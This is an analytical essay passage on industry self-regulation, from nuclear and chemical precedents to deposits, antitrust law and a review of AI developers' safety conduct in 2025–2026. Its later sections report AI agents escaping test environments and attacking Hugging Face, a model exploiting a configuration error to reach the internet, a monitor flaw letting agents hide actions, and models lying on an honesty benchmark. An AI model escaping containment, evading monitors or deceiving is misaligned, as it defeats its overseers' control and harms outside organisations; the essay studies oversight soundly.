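Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one utility said in the article that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

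If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then its board. The last step is suspension, which INPO had never used as of 2007. Suspension would make insurance harder to get, and INPO's ratings already affect what members pay for it. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), reads the inspection reports.

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how slowly private pressure can work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a confidential letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. An executive of the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). After a visit in December 1984, INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met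 him privately, and the next rating was a 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Engineers hired by the company to improve the operators' conduct had reported this to the company's managers without result, and then to the NRC. By then, INPO had been giving private warnings for more than two years. In September 1987 it gave the plant another 5. Pate did not ask the company to send his findings to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials until January 1988.

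Peach Bottom was an extreme case, and the industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. No plant had received a 5 for over a decade. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate its influence from the NRC's.

Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged the organisation highly successful. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, summarise the advantages he thought it had: there were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a firm if INPO could not. Safety also saved the companies money. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear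 safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer saves nothing comparable by testing whether its model could help strangers make a pathogen.

New firms may not accept the arrangement. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC also planned to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair cited the industry's own safety culture as justification. If INPO works because its members fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

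### The chemical industry without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1989 with much weaker enforcement. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The main trade association made its members adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member, but King and Lenox report that it had never done so for breaking the code.

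King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, then compared the result with what they would expect given the facility's size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. But no version of the analysis showed that membership helped.

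Total emissions fell by almost half over the period, so the association could point to real progress. But after 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen" because outsiders could no longer tell them from careful firms. Pollution hurt chemical firms mainly through their reputation, whereas overfishing directly hurts a fishing community. The firms could therefore protect their reputation by changing public opinion without cutting emissions.

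King and Lenox proposed that informed outsiders should impose the sanctions. The association moved partway toward this by making outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the emissions of participating plants with those of other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

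That result is a reason not to treat an outside certificate as a substitute for penalties. The certifiers may also have checked the wrong thing. By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with what it called a modernised management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A plant can have good procedures and still pollute, so an AI inspectorate would need to check each model's test records.

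### Making a late penalty arrive early

A developer could hand over a deposit before each release and lose it if an inspector finds that it skipped a promised test. In the earlier example, A gains 4 by skipping a test, has an even chance of being found out, and expects to lose only 1.5 if its reputation suffers three years later.

Now replace that loss with a deposit, *D*, which A forfeits after one quarter. A contract fixes the amount, so there is no sanction decay, and the deposit deters A if

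0.5 × 0.95 × *D* ≥ 4.

A deposit of 8.4 is therefore enough. The table compares it with the reputational loss that would have the same effect after three years.

| Discount factor per quarter | Reputational loss needed after 12 quarters | Deposit needed after one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 104 | 8.4 |
| 0.81 | 705 | 9.9 |

The advantage is largest for impatient firms, which are the hardest to deter with a distant threat. The deposit also remains available if A runs out of money, provided an independent trustee holds it where A's creditors can't reach it.

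The calculation assumes that inspectors are as likely to discover the omission within a quarter as others are within three years. This requires inspectors, such as embedded evaluators, who have access to test records. If the inspectors have no chance of discovering the omission before A gets its money back, the deposit does nothing to deter it.

Honest firms bear a cost too. Suppose an inspection catches 80% of skipped tests but also wrongly flags 10% of firms that ran theirs. The deposit must then be at least 6.0, and an honest firm's expected loss is 0.57 each time. With a second, independent check in the same quarter, the minimum deposit rises to 6.7, but the expected loss drops to 0.06.

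Deposits would have to be large. If launching a quarter early is worth $400 million to A and the chance of discovery is 50%, A would need to deposit about $840 million. A rich developer could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to, and large firms might like the rule for that reason. Forfeited money would be better given to a fund for safety research than to rivals, who would profit from accusing A.

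A deposit punishes the firm, but the manager who skipped the test may have left by the time anyone finds out. Banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years so that they can cancel the payment if misconduct comes to light. Suppose a manager gets $2 million for launching on time and has an even chance of being caught after three years for skipping the test. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.95, the firm would have to hold back about $7.4 million to deter the manager. The firm might not be willing to cancel the payment, so an outside trustee should make that decision.

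Insurance can make a developer pay for a risk before any loss occurs, because insurers set prices in advance. If a skipped test adds a 1% chance of a $1,000 claim next year, the insurer should add $10 to the premium at renewal. By 1984, the nuclear insurer NEIL had made access to INPO's reports a condition of Philadelphia Electric's insurance. But the law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, whereas an AI developer may be able to go without it. Insurers also charge only for losses they would have to cover, so a policy capped at $1 billion gives a developer little reason to test for a catastrophe costing $100 billion.

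Permanent records in a public register work against sanction decay, because customers could still find a skipped test years later. An entry should also show when a firm has corrected the omission. Otherwise, a firm with one bad entry has less reason to avoid another.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the closest thing to an industry body for advanced AI. Its admission rules are a form of control. According to its *Membership* page in September 2024, firms had to show that they could develop or deploy advanced models at scale and to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks. The Forum also sought firms with a proven commitment to safety.

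Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes this sharing as voluntary, so a member that keeps a finding to itself doesn't necessarily break a rule.

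In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum website listed a safety research fund, the information-sharing initiative, and working groups on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, security and safety frameworks. It listed no programme for inspecting or disciplining members.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Each firm checks itself | No inspection programme listed |
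| What members must do | Meet detailed standards and fix the problems inspectors find | Adopt the code and report progress | Meet the admission criteria |
| Strongest sanction | Suspension, which would limit insurance | Expulsion | No disciplinary programme listed |

The Forum could become more like INPO by requiring members to give access to their test records. It would then need something valuable to withhold, such as a seat in the working groups or early access to shared tests. Neither is likely to be worth much compared with a three-month lead. The Forum also has no regulator like the NRC behind it, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

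### What competition law allows

American competition law prohibits firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers jointly agreed to delay their models or stop selling computing power to A, a court could treat this as a cartel restricting supply or a boycott of a competitor. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members.

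A safety motive is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1982 the Court held a society of mechanical engineers liable after people connected with one manufacturer had used the society's safety code to portray a competitor's boiler device as unsafe. An AI inspectorate would face the same risk if one developer's employees helped to judge a competitor.

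Expelling a member can be lawful. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that a buying group for office-supply stores had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member store. To prove an automatic violation, the store had to show that the group had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. Expulsion from an AI industry body deters a developer only if membership is valuable, but the more the developer needs membership, the greater the legal risk of expelling it.

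In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving less official guidance. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked for comments on data sharing and on "conditional dealing with competitors", which could cover a rule that members share only with firms that run their tests.

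The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded in May by asking for guidance specific to AI safety and security. There is a precedent, since the two agencies issued a joint statement on cooperation between competitors during the COVID-19 pandemic, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. The old guidelines contained "safety zones" for low-risk collaborations. The main one covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, so the leading AI developers would probably have been too big for it.

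Sharing information also carries risks. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the government's settlement with Agri Stats, a data service for meat producers. The government had alleged that Agri Stats' reports helped producers raise prices and reduce output. An AI body should therefore collect test records and reports of security flaws, but keep prices, launch dates and plans for computing capacity away from rivals.

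The industry body is probably safest if it publishes objective rules, employs inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and lets an accused firm respond and appeal. It could then publish its findings and leave each customer, insurer and supplier to decide alone how to react. Deposits may also be safer in a contract between A and a large customer than in an agreement among rivals. A joint slowdown is much riskier, and firms that want one should first ask the Department of Justice for its view or seek a law that permits the slowdown.

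## Checking whether AI developers have changed their behaviour

The Frontier Model Forum lists no programme for inspecting its members, so pressure on AI developers has come from staff at rival firms, the developers' own employees, journalists and the public, acting separately. Between spring 2025 and December 2026, several developers published missing reports, paused training or held back a model after criticism. The criticism may not have been the reason, because the same firms also faced new laws, a federal investigation and accidents alarming enough to make them slow down anyway.

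### A test to apply to each case

Six questions help to separate these causes:

- What did the developer omit?
- When did outsiders learn of it?
- Who reacted?
- What did the reaction cost the firm?
- What did the firm do differently afterwards?
- What else could explain the change?

The fifth question needs the most care because a firm that publishes a missing report hasn't necessarily run any tests it had skipped. A firm can also weaken its policy and stay as careful as before, or strengthen it and keep skipping tests.

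Other than sanctions, the main possible causes of a change are the law, government pressure, the firm's own fear of an accident, and a planned share sale. A change made because of a law will probably come close to a legal deadline and go about as far as the law requires. A change made out of fear should follow an accident or a worrying test result, even if no outsider knows about it. A planned share sale could lead a firm to test less or more, because investors like new products but dislike scandals.

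A change in behaviour is evidence of outside pressure only if the firm would have been less likely to make it without the pressure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that pressure influenced a firm. After a bad accident, the firm would pause training with a probability of 90% if pressure mattered and 80% if it didn't. Seeing the pause should raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Suppose instead that the firm lets outside evaluators publish unflattering findings, which it would do with a probability of 60% if pressure mattered and 20% if it didn't. Seeing that change should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. The numbers are invented, but a pause in training can be weaker evidence of pressure than a less dramatic change to the evaluators' contract.

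### Two late reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, although in 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Anyone could see on launch day that the card was missing. Researchers and journalists complained, and Google replied that it had tested the model and would publish the documentation when the model left its experimental phase.

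Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. A fuller technical report in June included results from tests for these capabilities, one of which had set off an early warning for hacking ability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

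By Google's account, it had done the testing and only a document was missing. Google had also said it would publish the document anyway, so the criticism may at most have led Google to publish it sooner or add more detail. The complaints had no visible effect on Google's business.

Google's handling of a later model is more informative. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors developers' safety policies, asked Google about those evaluations. A spokesperson first said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied to the update, and later that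 Google had run additional ones before launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. If that is right, Google was still releasing models before documenting them, though the gap had shrunk from three weeks to one. By then, California's SB 53 required a report on each new frontier model, so the law could explain the shorter gap just as well as the earlier criticism could.

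xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Within about a week, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI for this. Theirs is one of the clearest peer sanctions in the industry so far, since employees of two rivals criticised a named firm for a specific omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The results were not public.

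On 20 August, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a fuller safety framework, which Gallagher notes was six months past xAI's own deadline. The criticism may have contributed, but xAI had other reasons to publish that summer. European Union rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Grok had also posted antisemitic messages on X shortly before the launch, so xAI needed to repair its reputation regardless of its rivals' criticism.

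The new framework soon failed to constrain xAI. xAI had said in it that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own in software may be the more dangerous kind. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. The lower rate might reflect real work on honesty or training aimed at the benchmark.

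xAI ran the test on Grok Code Fast 1 and published the score, so it had nothing left to disclose. It still released the model despite the result. Rivals who demand only a missing document from a firm may get it without changing what the firm releases.

### Promises that became weaker

The next two cases concern rules that developers wrote for themselves. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has included a "marginal risk" clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

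If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 3, the clause might let OpenAI drop to 4, but not to 3. This is milder than the trigger strategy in the two-firm game, in which B abandons its tests. If two developers both adopted the clause, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. A third developer without the clause could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

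The clause is a weak deterrent. A rival that cuts its safeguards might lose part of its lead when OpenAI does the same, but OpenAI would first have to investigate and make an announcement. Headlines in April 2025 mostly described the clause as permission to lower standards, and that criticism did OpenAI no obvious harm. The clause changed what OpenAI had promised, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would know when to react.

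In February 2026, critics disputed whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. They said the framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

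The framework's text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's. In its table of requirements, the row for "High" cybersecurity capability lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, does mention long-range autonomy. There was no arbiter to settle the question before launch, so the dispute didn't delay the model.

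Anthropic made the best-known change the same month, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", which is the dilemma shown in the two-firm table.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A firm that must stop when a test goes badly has a reason to choose an easier test or interpret the results generously. Outsiders would strengthen that incentive if they punished bad results as harshly as missing ones.

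Gallagher thinks competition explains more, and notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53. The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so those that want to keep their freedom have a reason to put less in them.

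The criticism doesn't seem to have harmed Anthropic much, and it didn't lead the company to restore its promise to pause. Nine months later, a spokesperson still said only that the company "may" slow down. Even so, Anthropic paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026 and announced in November that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Outsiders can't tell whether the old rule would have required longer pauses, because Anthropic no longer has to say when a model would have triggered it.

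### What OpenAI's staff knew

The closest public parallel to Firm A's skipped test came to light after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had told senior executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next.

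The Times had seen the messages, but it is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the two employees spoke anonymously. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. However, OpenAI's August post on pacing model development partly supports the employees' account. In it, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and experiment in which models used tools.

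OpenAI ran the tests but left out a safeguard while running them. Employees knew about this at once, as the earlier comparison of possible punishers would suggest. Outsiders learned of the gap in August and of the ignored warnings at about the end of September. The attack had happened by then, so the observation lag was longer than the harm lag. No customer or rival could have punished OpenAI in time to prevent it, and the employees who could have gone public earlier chose to use internal channels.

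In response, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training on 20 July, and then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

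These are changes in conduct, though at first only OpenAI could vouch for them. When METR and Redwood Research attacked the monitoring system in a pilot exercise, they found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

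Outside criticism probably didn't start the summer pauses. Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already pausing some evaluations when they announced their models' break-ins. The firms may have acted partly because they expected criticism once the news came out, which is how a deterrent is supposed to work. But a company whose research systems have just been compromised has an urgent reason to pause even if it expects no criticism.

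OpenAI slowed development further in August for a different reason: its Astra model might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI stated that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The April 2025 version is stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI set stricter standards and let the Astra work that met them continue. A promise made 16 months earlier may therefore have influenced its decision, which is encouraging for safety frameworks in general.

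A pause in one project needn't slow the whole firm. In the week after the August restrictions, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by about 17%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that this increase offset most of the decline. If Astra-class models had been using 25 of every 100 processors, for example, they would have lost about 15 and the other models would have gained about 13. Anyone checking whether a developer has slowed down should therefore ask about its total computing use, not only about the paused project.

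### The September pause and the shelved model

In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

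OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so outsiders may have believed for about three weeks that the pause was still in force. A developer could gain goodwill from a pause that has already ended. Anyone who rewards a firm for pausing should also ask for the restart date.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after running its own tests, so its internal safety process worked at least this once. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from academics the next day. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it.

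Baronchelli's comparison also suggests a commercial explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. OpenAI found that the model often ignored instructions, which paying customers would soon have noticed. The company also still had something new to sell, because the next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. A model that followed instructions perfectly but could help a stranger make a pathogen would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

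### Resignations, letters and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the two firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Four days later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. More than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier".

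Four days is short enough to suggest a connection, but Amodei may have been working on the essay for much longer. The essay and the petition were also only statements and did not themselves change how anyone tests a model.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives more specific evidence that employees influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also came to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Staff said they had helped change its attitude to regulation. One of OpenAI's investors told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This fits the earlier argument that staff can penalise developers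 that skip tests.

OpenAI's spokesperson disagreed about the cause and said the company's policy depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and that they expected some regulation and wanted to influence its content. All three explanations, including the employees', could be true. Whatever the cause, outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's testing from its change of position on laws.

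On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that all three had recently posted about AI safety. One, Tomek Korbak, had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. The BBC understood that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*.

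Even if that is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Researchers who aren't sure what they may share will probably share less, and losing that information could matter more than a thousand signatures.

David Robinson worked more closely on testing before he resigned from OpenAI. He had helped draft the company's framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an Atlantic article summarised by The Indian Express, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements could be true, because a company can pause when it sees a warning sign and still rush its work at other times.

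*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, found that the worries had continued. Many employees no longer believed that the firms could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted the firms to stop training new ones. Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

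Some of Mills' sources discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But if customers and journalists react only when a developer releases a model without testing it, the developer can avoid that reaction by using the model only internally.

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay six days after this report. The report probably didn't prompt it, because the spokesperson had already told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Democratic lawmakers also responded to the story. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. If Congress called them to testify, the firms would from then on be responding to political pressure,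 even though employees had started it.

### How far OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge

The best evidence that one developer can influence another is Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Nobody had threatened OpenAI with a penalty, but refusing would have looked bad next to Anthropic's commitment. In the economists' model of the race to AGI, a credible commitment by one firm similarly makes its competitors more careful.

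Altman's promise was dated 12 September. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors, on 29 September. The accord therefore can't have caused the promise unless the companies already knew what it would contain, but it may well have affected what they did next. In October, Anthropic cited both its own commitment and the accord when it gave METR access similar to an employee's.

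On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access, and he takes the silence about the promise as a sign of retreat. He accepts that this first phase might lead to something better.

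The agreements still improved on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

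It is less clear whether these assessors would notice a skipped test. Apollo has a team of six working for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR's first assessment of alignment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Neither is responsible for checking that OpenAI ran every test it promised in its framework. A firm in OpenAI's position could cooperate fully with both and still skip a biological test on another model.

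### Whether the state explains the changes

Fines alone seem too small to explain much of any change in developers' behaviour. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, launching a quarter early was worth $400 million to Firm A, so A would profit from skipping a test even if it were certain to be fined. The law's requirement to have a framework may matter more than its fines, because it gives employees and journalists something definite to compare with a firm's behaviour. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and could already be influencing what developers write in their frameworks.

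The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is a more plausible cause of the pauses. An official confirmed in late September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A firm under investigation has a reason to document its precautions and avoid another accident. If the companies knew about the inquiry by July, it could have contributed to every pause from then on.

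Trump called the voluntary September accord "morally binding". But he also dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax" that would help China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Pressure from him might explain why the firms accepted outside auditors, but it is a poor explanation for why they paused training.

Share sales could explain some of the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, when a reputation for recklessness could have lowered the price. But Anthropic had already completed its sale when it announced its training delay. It could still have wanted to impress its new shareholders, and Amodei had told them that the company wouldn't speed up until it was confident about safety.

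The table gives a rough judgement for each case. "Known cost" means a loss that someone has linked to the omission, so "none" doesn't rule out a loss that nobody has linked to it.

| Case | What was missing, and when outsiders knew | Who reacted, and known cost | What changed | Other causes that fit | Likely role of informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A report; launch day | Researchers, press, British politicians; none | Google published the report, then was late again in 2026 | Google's own plan to publish; later SB 53 | Small |
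| Grok 4, 2025 | A report; launch day | Rivals' researchers; none | xAI published a report and a framework, then released a model over its own limit | EU rules; the scandal over Grok's posts | Moderate for the documents, little for conduct |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Nothing; a looser promise, public at once | Press; none | Only the promise | Competition | None visible |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | A promise withdrawn; public at once | Watchdogs and commentators; none | The promise; Anthropic later paused anyway | Competition; later, fear of accidents | Little |
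| OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | A safeguard; after the attack | Staff, press, evaluators; delays and extra computing, mostly self-imposed | Pauses and wider monitoring | The accident; OpenAI's framework; the FTC | Moderate at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Nothing known; OpenAI acted on its tests | OpenAI's own researchers; a lost release | OpenAI held the model back | An unreliable product; the FTC; a planned share sale | Moderate, mostly from staff |
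| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Nothing known | Staff concerns; at least six weeks | Later training, more safety staff | Fear of an accident; new shareholders | Unclear |
| Evaluator access, autumn 2026 | Independent checks; already public | A rival's pledge, staff; none | Employee-like access at Anthropic, narrower access at OpenAI | The White House accord; the FTC | Probably substantial |
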